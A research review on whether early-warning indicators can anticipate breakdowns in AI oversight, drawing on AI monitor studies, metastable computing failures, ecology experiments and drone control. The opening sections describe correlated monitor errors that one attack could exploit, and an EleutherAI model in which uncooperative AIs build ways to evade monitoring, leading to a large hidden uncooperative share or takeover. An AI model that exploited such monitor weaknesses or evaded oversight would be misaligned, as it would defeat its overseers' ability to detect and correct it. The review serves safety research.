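Four monitors that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent, and 1 in 10 if they all made the same errors. Real monitors are somewhere in between, and several studies suggest that their errors overlap a lot.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models grade other models' answers. One judge graded about 8,700 answers from each of more than thirty models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the mistakes of more capable models tended to be more alike. A developer who upgrades both the agent and its monitor could therefore get a monitor that is better on average but more likely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

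Making monitors more capable doesn't reliably prevent oversight failures. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine language models acting as monitors all missed much of a signal that a trivial mechanical check could catch, with no sign that the more capable models did better. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors relying on the same evidence could fail together.

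The shared errors these studies measure make a stack easier to defeat with one attack, but that weakness doesn't have to get worse with time. Shared errors would create a feedback loop if developers used the judgements of current models to train new agents and monitors, so that each generation learned the mistakes the previous one missed. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they watch and take part in the same feedback loops. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments.

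### When repairs keep a system down

Reviewers can also run out of time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, lists among its concerns oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. Systems with similar accuracy can need substantially different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%.

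An overload outlasts its cause only if it creates more work or reduces the capacity to do that work. In the invented review team, for example, rushed reviewers created more work by sending cases back. It is unknown whether overloads outlast their causes in AI review queues, but they have done so many times in computing.

Large online services run on many computers that send each other requests. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that continues after its cause has gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) then searched hundreds of public incident reports for examples. Their paper, *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, describes 22 such failures at 11 organisations, including one from inside Twitter. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable failures.

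Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from a background task cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, so the computers that sent them retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and the retries continue.

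These failures are a useful precedent for self-correcting oversight because sensible repairs sustain them. Retrying is a good way to recover from one lost request, but many retries together keep the system overloaded even after the original fault is fixed. In more than half of the incidents, engineers had to shed load, for example by throttling or dropping requests. The longest outage lasted over three days.

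Huang and colleagues also calculate the load at which a service becomes vulnerable to lasting failure. If the software retries each request at most twice, retries can at most triple the load. A service with a capacity of 1,000 will therefore recover from any temporary overload as long as its normal load is below 333. Between 333 and 1,000 it works normally, but a large enough or long enough disturbance can cause a lasting failure. Companies choose to run in this range because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

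AI oversight might behave similarly if blocked agents retry. When a monitor rejects an agent's action, the agent may attempt the task another way, and each attempt needs another review. During a burst of false alarms, these retries could keep the review queue full even after someone has fixed the faulty monitor. This is an analogy, but operators could check it by counting how many reviews a single blocked task generates.

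The precedent is less encouraging for early warning, because most of the failures began with a sudden event. Engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration, accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. If the normal load had been rising beforehand, backlogs would have cleared more slowly, as they did for the review team with little spare capacity. But a system can also become more vulnerable without slowing. Raising the retry limit from two to nine lowers the safe load from 333 to 100, yet small backlogs clear as fast as before as long as nothing times out.

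Engineers have therefore turned to modelling the feedback itself. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable. Testing the real system can cause a failure, as it did at Twitter when engineers ran a peak load test on a busy day. Longer queues made the service spend more time clearing unused memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queues further. Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed Bronson and colleagues' work, notes that people in control engineering, operations research and health care have long known about similar failures.

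### A race between monitoring and evasion

In 2026 EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, published a model that combines several of these feedbacks. David Johnston designed it with substantial help from AI models, as a first step towards an early-warning system for loss of control over AI. The model tracks the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI. Cooperative labour makes later systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour makes them harder to oversee, and each kind tends to produce more of itself. At the start, 5% of AI labour is uncooperative.

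New uncooperative labour has two sources. The first is leakage, in which people or cooperative AIs accidentally produce uncooperative behaviour. The central estimate is that this affects about 6% of what they produce. The second is self-propagation, in which existing uncooperative labour produces more of itself. The model assumes it does this as effectively as cooperative labour does.

Monitoring works against both. People and cooperative AIs build up a stock of monitoring methods, *m*, while a stock of ways to escape notice, *e*, also grows. Developers can observe a share m/(m + e) of misbehaviour, which starts at 50%. Uncooperative AIs add to *e* deliberately, but it also grows because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch, even when nobody is hiding anything.

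Observing a fault doesn't remove it, so the model also keeps track of the fixed share, meaning the part of all misbehaviour that developers have both found and corrected. This starts at about 28%. Once AI does nearly all the work, the uncooperative part of new production is roughly

(1 − fixed share) × [leakage × (1 − q) + q]

where *q* is the current uncooperative share. With *q* at 5%, leakage at 0.062 and a fixed share of 28%, this comes to 7.8%. New production is then less cooperative than existing labour, so *q* rises. Today the model has human labour at five times the amount of AI labour, which dilutes self-propagation enough to hold *q* near 5%. That protection fades as AI takes over the work.

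#### A quarter uncooperative

In the central run, *q* rises and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Solving the equations for this plateau shows that monitoring has fallen behind, with developers observing only about a third of the misbehaviour and having fixed about a fifth. Audits would therefore report a rate of 8 or 9%.

The decline is gradual. AI labour reaches the level of human labour, a point called parity, after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later and takes more than five years after parity to reach 20%. EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain parameters. Among the runs that ended above 20%, a quarter crossed that line within about five months of parity. So failure can be fast, but it is usually smooth, with no single moment at which people lose control.

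Changing the initial uncooperative share, the leakage from human work or people's relative skill at monitoring doesn't prevent the bad outcome in the central run either. The run still converges to the same long-run path. If the system had two stable states within reach, where it ended up would depend on where it began. Over the range EleutherAI tried, it behaves as if it had a single, undesirable stable state.

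This smoothness comes partly from the model's design, since each run holds leakage and most other parameters constant. EleutherAI notes that a sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure, and that slightly more pessimistic parameters lead to complete takeover. The published equations contain a fold. With the other parameters at their central values, the stable uncooperative share rises from 25% at a leakage of 0.062 to 32% at 0.070 and 45% at 0.078. At a leakage of about 0.080, the stable share meets an unstable share near 55% and both vanish, leaving takeover as the only outcome.

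EleutherAI does not report this calculation, and it shouldn't carry much weight. The fold lies where the group considers its model least reliable, because developers would presumably react if a large share of their AI labour turned uncooperative. But the calculation does show that the same model can have both a smooth decline over time and a hidden threshold. It also suggests that early warning would be difficult in practice, because small disturbances near the 25% plateau take several years to fade at the model's central growth rate, while major AI models are replaced about every six months.

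#### Telling good paths from bad

EleutherAI tested the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe, a simpler warning sign than slow recovery. Of the sampled runs, 35% ended well, meaning that the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. Among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI labour equalled human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the rest. The same comparison when AI labour had grown to five times human labour gave 79% and 22%.

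This is useful, but an alarm based on it would go off too often. Judging from the percentages, observed misbehaviour had already risen by the time of parity in about four fifths of all runs, including about two thirds of those that ended well. The later reading is better but leaves less time to act.

Low observed misbehaviour also can't show that a path is good, because every good path in the sample had a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Observed misbehaviour can sometimes reveal a bad path, though. By parity, about a third of the runs were already more than one point away from every good path.

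Sudden failures were easier to notice than slow ones. Uncooperative AIs need time to develop ways of hiding, so a sudden increase in their number causes a temporary rise in observed misbehaviour before monitoring deteriorates. A gradual increase may not cause this rise. These tests provide no direct evidence about variance or autocorrelation, because the main runs differ only in their parameters and contain no random shocks. In a separate exploratory analysis, letting leakage and self-propagation vary over time lowered the share of runs that ended well from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

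#### How much rests on guesses

Many of the model's most important numbers have little evidence behind them. EleutherAI estimates that developers can observe between 30% and 90% of misbehaviour today. It assumes that uncooperative labour is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, but says it has no strong reason to rule out a factor of ten. It has no direct measurement of self-propagation, and it assumes that leakage from AI work will match leakage from human work. The rate at which developers fix known faults is better supported by evidence. In repeated audit scores from five Anthropic model reports, known misbehaviour halved about every four months.

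Changing these numbers can reverse the result. Halving the leakage from AI work keeps the uncooperative share below 10%, and so does tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known faults six times as fast. But even extremely fast repairs leave the share at about 8%, because developers can't fix faults they haven't found.

The most important assumption may be that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is mostly untrue today, but makes the assumption because it expects self-propagating misbehaviour to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour did reproduce itself, uncooperative labour would settle at around 1.5% instead of 25%.

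## How well have the indicators worked in ecosystems?

Ecologists have tested the indicators in experiments that pushed populations and lakes towards collapse, and on monitoring records from ecosystems that nobody was manipulating. The indicators mostly behaved as the theory predicts in the experiments, but they were often no better than guessing on the monitoring records.

### Yeast, bacteria and water fleas

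The cleanest experiment, reported in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012), used baker's yeast. Yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell also feeds on sugar its neighbours have digested, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each population to fresh food and threw away the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one cell in 750, so raising the factor amounted to raising the death rate.

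The team started populations at many densities and found, for a range of dilution factors, both the stable density and the density below which a population could not recover. These two densities moved closer together as the dilution factor rose, and they met at a factor of about 1,600. Earlier studies had inferred their folds from models, but this team located one by experiment.

They then followed at least 46 settled populations at each dilution factor for five days. Fluctuations in density, relative to the average, began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000 and eventually more than quadrupled. Above 1,200, the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week. Skewness showed no trend.

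In another part of the experiment, Dai and colleagues gave populations at factors between 250 and 825 a one-day dose of salt. Those at the low factors recovered, but those at the higher ones died out. Recovery speed and the capacity to survive a large shock may well decline together near a fold, but here the salt was already killing populations at factors of 825 or less, while the fluctuations did not grow much until about 1,000.

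Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, measured recovery directly. They grew cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria that shade one another from harmfully strong light. They raised the light slightly each day until both cultures collapsed, within about a month. Every four or five days they flushed in fresh medium, which removed 3–5% of the bacteria, and timed the regrowth. Regrowth slowed as the light increased, and the slowing began well before the collapse. Autocorrelation in the small background fluctuations also rose, but variance showed no trend.

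The flushes served the same purpose as planted tests in oversight, and they gave a more dependable signal than the background fluctuations. Veraart and colleagues also measured the efficiency of the bacteria's light-harvesting system, which fell linearly as the light increased and was close to zero at the collapse, even though the population stayed fairly dense until then. Anyone who knew how strong light damages these cells could have tracked this efficiency instead of the generic statistics. Veraart and colleagues concluded that slowing can help to rank systems from resilient to fragile but can't predict when a system will collapse.

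Recovery times also get harder to measure as a tipping point approaches. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports that when yeast populations were near the tipping point, the signal was harder to separate from the noise, and the researchers had to watch each population for longer.

John Drake and Blaine Griffen had already reported warning signs in a 2010 experiment on water fleas in a deteriorating environment. Dai and colleagues think those populations probably passed through a transcritical bifurcation, a threshold at which a population shrinks smoothly to zero instead of dropping suddenly. Recovery also slows before this kind of threshold.

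### Adding bass to a lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the method in Peter Lake, Wisconsin. The lake contained many small fish and only 39 adult largemouth bass, which prey on them. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in summer 2009. They expected the small fish to dwindle and the zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) to shift towards larger species, whose heavier grazing would make the algae fluctuate. A nearby lake where bass already dominated served as a control. Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes.

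In July 2009 the estimated recovery rate in Peter Lake stayed close to zero for more than three weeks, and AC1 approached 1. Variance was high for most of that season. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae. The warning came about 13 months before the change was complete.

The indicators changed only after the lake's food web had begun to reorganise. The added bass set off a burst of breeding, and by late August 2009 the lake held roughly 1,300 young bass. Some of the extra variance may also have come from the swings in algae that the researchers expected during the transition, which raise variance whether or not recovery is slow.

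Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal for detection. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a control lake exposed to the same weather. They also had predictions from a model of Peter Lake. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledged that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring and may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

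### Stopping a bloom

The bass experiment left open whether a warning gives people time to act. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), a study led by Michael Pace, tested this. The researchers gradually added nutrients to an experimental lake until its indicators crossed limits set in advance, then stopped. They left a second lake alone and enriched a third throughout. According to the University of Virginia, algal growth in the experimental lake quickly declined, and conditions came to resemble those in the untouched lake. A large bloom formed in the third lake. Pace said the system detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

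This is the best evidence from ecology that people can act on an indicator in real time. The researchers had to set their limits before they knew the outcome, which is rare in studies of early warning. The result is weaker evidence that the indicators had detected a tipping point. Algae need nutrients, so cutting off the supply would probably have reduced the algae whether or not the lake was near a tipping point.

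In *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016), Pace also limited the practical claim to lakes where people can quickly reduce nutrients or treat the algae, and added that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

### Nine lakes nobody was steering

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the indicators on long plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They first checked which lakes had been through a critical transition. A lake qualified only if its plankton numbers jumped over time, jumped in response to a small change in conditions (temperature, nitrate and phosphorus), clustered around two levels, and showed signs of hysteresis.

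Four of the 18 plankton records qualified, counting plant-like and animal plankton separately in each lake. No lake qualified for both types, and Lake Mendota, where earlier research had identified a regime shift, qualified for neither. Many of the records that did not qualify contained abrupt changes, but not the kind the indicators are meant to precede.

The team then ran the indicators on 44 records that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. For each method, they removed trends and seasons in whichever way worked best on the transitioning lakes, which should make the results look better than they otherwise would. The best methods combined several records and used a window that grew as data arrived. They had a 59% chance of classifying a case correctly from monthly data and a 71% chance (uncertainty range 47% to 87%) from yearly data. The classic procedure, a sliding window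 on a single record, had a 29% chance on yearly data.

An overall score may not show that a method gives nearly every record the same answer. The hit rate below is the chance of an alarm before a real transition, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when no critical transition was coming. EWSNet is a machine-learning model trained to estimate the probability of a transition, and O'Brien and colleagues tested versions trained on scaled and unscaled data. The last method looks for the combination of species whose fluctuations are most strongly autocorrelated. It performed best overall of any indicator.

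| Method | Data | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |
| Most autocorrelated combination | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Most autocorrelated combination | Yearly | 70% | 48% |

At the monthly rates, unscaled EWSNet would raise the alarm for 92% of the records heading for a transition (about 40 of 44), but also for about 194 of the 242 others. Only 17% of its alarms would be right, and 15% of all the records were heading for a transition anyway, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of a coming transition.

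Some transitions may have been missed because many of the records followed a single genus of plankton, and a genus that played little part in its lake's transition would not necessarily slow down beforehand. This would not explain the false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification of the lakes a best guess, since observations alone cannot prove that a fold was involved. They report that their results broadly agree with earlier tests on aquatic ecosystems, which had examined only the classic indicators.

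Individual success stories are harder to weigh. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a sediment record from a lake that flickered between clear and murky for years before it turned murky for good. But a single lake that is known to have collapsed cannot show how often other lakes flicker and then recover.

### Ten beehives

A honeybee study that Proverbio and colleagues published in November 2026 follows one case from theory to prediction. The team first analysed three published models of a colony in which the death rate of foragers, the bees that collect food, slowly rises. In all three, the colony dwindles to nothing through a transcritical bifurcation rather than a fold, but the indicators could still work in principle.

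The team next simulated the simplest model with random shocks at a series of death rates, and checked whether variance and AC1 rose from each death rate to the next. They found no lasting, statistically significant trend at any sampling interval with 365 days of data. Significant trends appeared only after about 1,600 days of data, far longer than a colony typically lives.

Even these figures come from more favorable conditions than a beekeeper would face. Each death rate had its own record of 365 or 1,600 days, with conditions held constant, so the one-year test used about ten years of simulated data. A beekeeper would have only one year of data, and the death rate would change during that year.

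The model's own recovery times help to explain why it needs so much data. Solving the published equations with the paper's parameter values gives a recovery time of about 75 days when 25% of foragers die each day, and about 450 days at 34%, just below the critical rate of about 35.5%. Near the threshold, a one-year record is shorter than a single recovery time. (The paper itself lists recovery rates that correspond to 13 to 18 days, but its equations do not appear to produce them.)

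#### The temperature records

The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Researchers left five hives in one apiary untreated, and *Varroa* mites infested them. They treated the other five, which were 4 km away, for mites. All the treated colonies survived, but four of the five untreated ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November, and observers estimated the number of bees about once a month.

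Proverbio and colleagues calculated the indicators as someone monitoring the hives would have had to, using only the data available up to each date. Variance and AC1 often rose, particularly in the infested hives, but they rose in surviving hives too. The table gives each indicator's AUC, the chance that it ranks a colony that collapsed above one that survived, with 0.5 being no better than guessing:

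| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| AC1 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |
| Spectral reddening | not tested | 0.50 |

Mean temperature did best, although it does not measure slowing down. This makes sense for a transcritical bifurcation, because the healthy state declines steadily as the system approaches the threshold. An earlier study had recommended minimum temperature, but here it did no better than guessing.

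With so few hives, the differences between these numbers mean little. For four collapsed colonies and six survivors, a random indicator's AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and no value in the table is further from 0.5 than that. We therefore can't conclude from these data that mean temperature works, or that variance does worse than chance. All four collapses also happened in the same apiary, so an indicator could have scored well by responding to the mites or to something else about that site.

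The team set the alarm threshold at the best trade-off between hits and false alarms for mean temperature, and counted an alarm when the trend stayed above it for at least five days. With the 20-minute data, all ten hives set off an alarm. With the daily averages, all six survivors did, but only two of the four colonies that collapsed. The alarms tended to come somewhat earlier in the fragile hives, and three of the four alarms there preceded an abrupt change in the temperature record by three to five weeks. Nobody knows exactly when the colonies died, so the true lead time is uncertain.

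Temperature was also a poor proxy for colony strength. Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer. In several hives the temperature stayed steady from August to October while the number of bees fell, and in others it dropped while the colony stayed the same size or grew. Slow movements already dominated the natural fluctuations, which left little room for a further shift toward them. Some abrupt changes in variance and AC1 coincided with people handling the sensors.

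### Why the experiments did better

In the laboratory, researchers knew what was driving the population towards collapse and could change it slowly. They had also chosen systems where they had good reason to expect a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues had neither advantage. They had to reconstruct what was driving change in each lake from three environmental measurements, and most of the changes they found were not critical transitions.

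The second lake was a control that helped rule out other explanations for the variance in Peter Lake, such as an unusual summer. Long-term monitoring rarely includes a control, so analysts have to use statistics to separate a loss of resilience from the effects of weather, seasons and changes in sampling. In the nine-lake study, the choice of statistical method had a large effect on the results.

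Experimenters can also replace a long record with many short ones. Dai and colleagues could estimate the size of the fluctuations in five days because they had at least 46 populations at each dilution factor. Near the tipping point, where fluctuations lasted about a week, readings from a single population would have to be about two weeks apart to be roughly independent. Collecting 46 such readings would take nearly two years, with conditions held constant throughout.

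The honeybee study had several of the advantages of an experiment. The researchers knew about the mites, had treated hives for comparison and took 72 readings a day, but the indicators still failed to tell the colonies apart. The study lacked a frequent measurement of the colony's actual strength and a record that was long compared with the colony's recovery time, and more frequent readings do little to make up for either.

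### Can better indicators close the gap?

Defenders of the indicators can fairly object that many field tests apply them to changes they were never meant to predict. The theory covers only critical transitions, so if most abrupt changes in lakes are of other kinds, failing to predict those is no evidence against it. But O'Brien and colleagues could classify the changes only after they had happened. A lake manager trying to anticipate a collapse would need some other reason to expect a critical transition before relying on the indicators.

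Another reply is that the indicators measure resilience, not impending collapse. On this view, an alarm in a hive that survives may be correct, since the colony could have become fragile and survived by luck. Proverbio and colleagues rejected this reading for their data. All colonies become more fragile towards winter, so a beekeeper learns nothing new from an alarm that reflects only this.

They suggest that a rough warning a month ahead could be worth having if it leads to preventive action. That depends on what the action costs. When every hive sets off an alarm, following the alarms means treating every hive, which a beekeeper could do in August without temperature sensors. All five treated colonies survived.

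Some new indicators are designed to get more information from the same ecosystem. Spatial indicators depend less on a long record because they compare many places at once, much as the yeast experiment compared many populations. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that variance and correlation across the surface of an enriched lake changed before an algal bloom, with no discernible change in an unenriched lake. This is encouraging because the mixing of the water could easily have blurred the pattern, but the study was another deliberate experiment with a known driver and a control.

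Machine-learned classifiers, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) place in a "second generation" of methods, could in principle detect patterns that variance and AC1 miss. EWSNet's developers recommend tuning it on data that resemble the target system. O'Brien and colleagues did not, because they wanted to test it as a general tool, so its poor results on the lakes may understate what a tuned version could achieve. But tuning requires realistic examples of the system approaching collapse, which usually have to come from a model. O'Brien and colleagues wonder whether someone who already has such a model would learn more by using it directly.

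Proverbio and colleagues point out that many of these classifiers are trained on simulated systems built on the standard assumptions about slowing and noise. Hive temperatures violate those assumptions, so such a classifier might fail on them for the same reasons as the simple indicators, though Proverbio and colleagues did not test one. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes are more optimistic overall, but they still list prospective validation, meaning tests on collapses that have not happened yet, as a critical challenge for the field.

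O'Brien and colleagues favour measuring a community's current stability over predicting critical transitions. The measures they prefer use data to estimate how strongly species affect one another, and then calculate how stable the whole community is at a given time. They cite work in which one such index accurately identified vulnerable periods in fish communities. These measures do not require a tipping point, so they could also detect a loss of stability in an ecosystem that is declining gradually.

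## How well have they worked in engineered control systems?

Engineered control systems resemble AI oversight more closely than lakes do, because they work by correcting errors. A controller measures how far a machine is from its target and acts to bring it back, often hundreds of times a second. Engineers can also damage a machine on purpose and repeat the test as often as they like. Under these conditions, the indicators have been fairly good at detecting that a machine has become less stable. There is much less evidence that they can predict failures.

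### Corrections that arrive late

In the backlog model, recovery slowed because each extra fault led to less extra correction. A machine can instead become unstable because its controller corrects too strongly for how late the corrections arrive. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a weight on a spring. The controller pushes the weight towards the centre with a force of *K* times its displacement, but the motor needs several seconds to build up that force. By then the weight may already be on its way back, so the late push carries it past the centre. The controller's next push, in the other direction, is also late.

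As *K* rises, the swings take longer to die away, and above *K* = 4.59 they grow. Solving the published equations gives a recovery rate λ of 0.37 per second at *K* = 0.5, 0.22 at *K* = 1.5 and 0.09 at *K* = 3, so the recovery time rises from under 3 seconds to nearly 12. AC1 also rose in the simulations by van Beers and colleagues.

The swinging makes AC1 even more sensitive to the sampling interval than it was in the backlog model. Near the threshold, one full swing takes about 6.3 seconds. Readings 0.1 seconds apart are almost identical, but readings 1.6 seconds apart, a quarter of a swing, would have an AC1 near zero no matter how slowly the swings died away.

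This model also has no ridge, since the weight eventually returns from any distance when K is below 4.59. The example therefore links slow recovery to approaching instability but not to a reduced ability to survive large shocks.

### 247 flights with damaged propellers

Van Beers and colleagues tested the idea on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (2026). They cut 10% or 15% off the tip of one propeller and had the drone hover, fly in circles or move between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. They recorded 247 flights of about a minute each, 50 of them with undamaged propellers.

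A damaged propeller shakes the drone, and the shaking adds noise to the sensor readings the controller relies on. The controller overreacts, the rotor speeds start to oscillate, and the drone can climb out of control, which pilots call a flyaway. This happened consistently at around 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. At 10%, the drone still followed its path almost as closely as an undamaged one.

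The team calculated AC1 from each rotor's speed over 0.6-second windows and took the median for the whole flight. A reading from a flight with 10% damage had a 0.59 probability of being higher than one from an undamaged flight. With 15% damage, the probability was 0.76.

These probabilities look like the AUCs from the honeybee study, but they measure performance on an easier task. The bee researchers compared colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived, whereas Van Beers and colleagues compared damaged drones with undamaged ones, and all 247 flights ended without a crash. Their result is good evidence that AC1 can detect a shift between two known conditions, one of them closer to failure, but they didn't test whether it can identify flights that are about to fail.

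A single reading would be weak even as a damage detector. If the readings followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that went off for 5% of undamaged readings would go off for about 9% of readings at 10% damage and 26% at 15% damage. Combining readings from several rotors or flights should work better. The estimates are less certain than they look, because the statistical tests treat the four rotors' readings from each flight as independent.

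At 15% damage, AC1 typically rose by only 0.027. The rise stood out because undamaged flights varied so little, with half of their readings falling within a range slightly narrower than 0.027. An organisation whose normal operations changed from week to week would have trouble detecting such a small shift.

Some details suggest that AC1 responded to more than the size of the cut. Damage to a rear propeller raised it more than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sat towards the back and made the rear rotors work harder. But most of the rise came from the damaged rotor, so some of it could have been a local effect of vibration rather than slower recovery of the whole drone, and the flights alone are not enough to tell which.

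The team also flew a similar drone with different control software, Betaflight, which relies less on the sensors that propeller damage disturbs. A human pilot could still hover this drone with 55% damage, far more than the other drone tolerated. AC1 again rose with damage. How much damage is dangerous therefore depends on the controller, and a limit measured on one drone may be wrong for another.

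Van Beers and colleagues say the method needs a healthy baseline. If the machine is already close to instability when someone records that baseline, it may fail before AC1 rises noticeably. They also say that a rise does not show how far away the failure is or what is causing it. They compare the signal to ankle pain, which is a reason to be careful even if you don't know what is wrong.

### Balancing a pole

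Simulations allow researchers to push a system all the way to failure without changing anything else. In their September 2026 follow-up, van Beers and colleagues simulated a cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. They multiplied the force that topples the pole by a factor that grew from one set of runs to the next, with 100 runs at each level. The table gives their results, with the errors converted to degrees:

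| Toppling force (1 = normal) | Average error in pole angle | Median AC1 | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17° | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.14° | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.16° | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.59° | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 31° | not reported | 98% |

When the toppling force doubled, the error was about the same as at half the normal force because the controller was compensating, so someone watching only the pole would have seen no reason to worry. AC1, however, had already risen from 0.74 to 0.79. By the next level the error had quadrupled, and someone watching the pole would have noticed too, one step later than the rise in AC1.

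In a second experiment, the team made the cart lighter, which makes the system react faster than the controller can handle. AC1 rose from 0.70 with a 3 kg cart to 0.79 with a 0.2 kg cart, when the pole fell in one run out of 100. With a 0.1 kg cart, it fell in every run. Without measurement noise, the controller could still balance the pole on the 0.1 kg cart, so the upright state was still stable, but ordinary noise was enough to knock the pole over. This is better evidence than the spring case that rising AC1 can accompany a shrinking ability to survive disturbances.

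The two experiments also show that a baseline can easily mislead unless it comes from the same kind of operation. Both included the normal cart, with the same mass and toppling force, but its AC1 was 0.74 in the first experiment and 0.71 in the second. The obvious difference is that the first experiment started the cart slightly off-centre. The 0.03 gap is more than half the rise in AC1 produced by doubling the toppling force.

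### Choosing the signal and the windows

The pole experiment measured AC1 in the force of the cart's motor, not in the angle of the pole. A controller's effort can change while the quantity it controls stays nearly constant. On a cold night, for example, a thermostat keeps a house at 20 °C by running the boiler for longer. Van Beers and colleagues recommend measuring control effort, either in the controller's commands or in the response of the motor that carries them out. Hive temperature may have been a poor signal for the same reason, since bees hold it steady. In oversight, the nearest equivalent of control effort may be review workload.

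They also give rules for detrending and for the length of the AC1 window. Engineers first choose a frequency *F*ₘ that separates the controller's ordinary corrections from the faster activity in which instability tends to appear. If they take *F*ₛ measurements per second, the moving average they subtract should cover at most

D = Fₛ / (4Fₘ)

measurements, and the AC1 window should cover at least 8*D*. At the upper limit for *D*, the moving average spans a quarter of a cycle at the chosen frequency, and the AC1 window spans two full cycles.

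The cart's motor starts to lag noticeably at about 5 cycles per second, so the team set *F*ₘ at 6.25. With 100 measurements per second, *D* is 4 and the AC1 window is 32 measurements, or about a third of a second. Unlike the ecologists' default of half the record, these rules tie the window to the machine's speed, so someone has to know how quickly the controller and its motors should respond.

In the 247 flights, longer AC1 windows made damaged and undamaged drones harder to tell apart. But van Beers and colleagues suggest using a longer window when an instability might develop through slow swings, because detrending partly removes those swings. No window length helps anticipate a sudden fault, such as a propeller snapping off, and they exclude such faults from the method's scope.

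### What hovering can reveal

A fragile drone may hover well and lose control only when it has to turn hard. In the follow-up's simulations, AC1 revealed this weakness during hovering: it was higher the more thrust one rotor had lost. The simulated drone could hover even after the rotor lost 90% of its thrust, but with an 80% loss it crashed or strayed far off course in every figure-of-eight flight. The simulations left out the vibration of a damaged blade, so vibration is less likely to explain all of the rise in AC1 in the earlier flights.

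Results from the real flights were more mixed. The team flew five hovers at each of three levels of thrust loss: none, about 14.5% and 21.5%. AC1 was clearly higher at 21.5%, and with that much thrust loss the drone crashed in three of five figure-of-eight flights and repeatedly flew away in the other two. At 14.5%, AC1 during hovering was no different from the healthy drone's. It rose only during the figure-of-eight flights, which the drone completed.

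At 14.5%, the hover test correctly gave no warning about a task that the drone could perform, but it missed a loss of resilience that the harder task revealed. Whether the test failed therefore depends on its purpose. With five flights per condition, either result could be partly luck.

### Forecasting a crash

The best test of forecasting in this work uses recordings of drones that lost control. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, used 91 losses of control from four drones. In 83 of them, pilots deliberately spun the drone so fast that delays in its motors set off growing oscillations in the other directions, until it tipped past 90 degrees. The other eight were flyaways.

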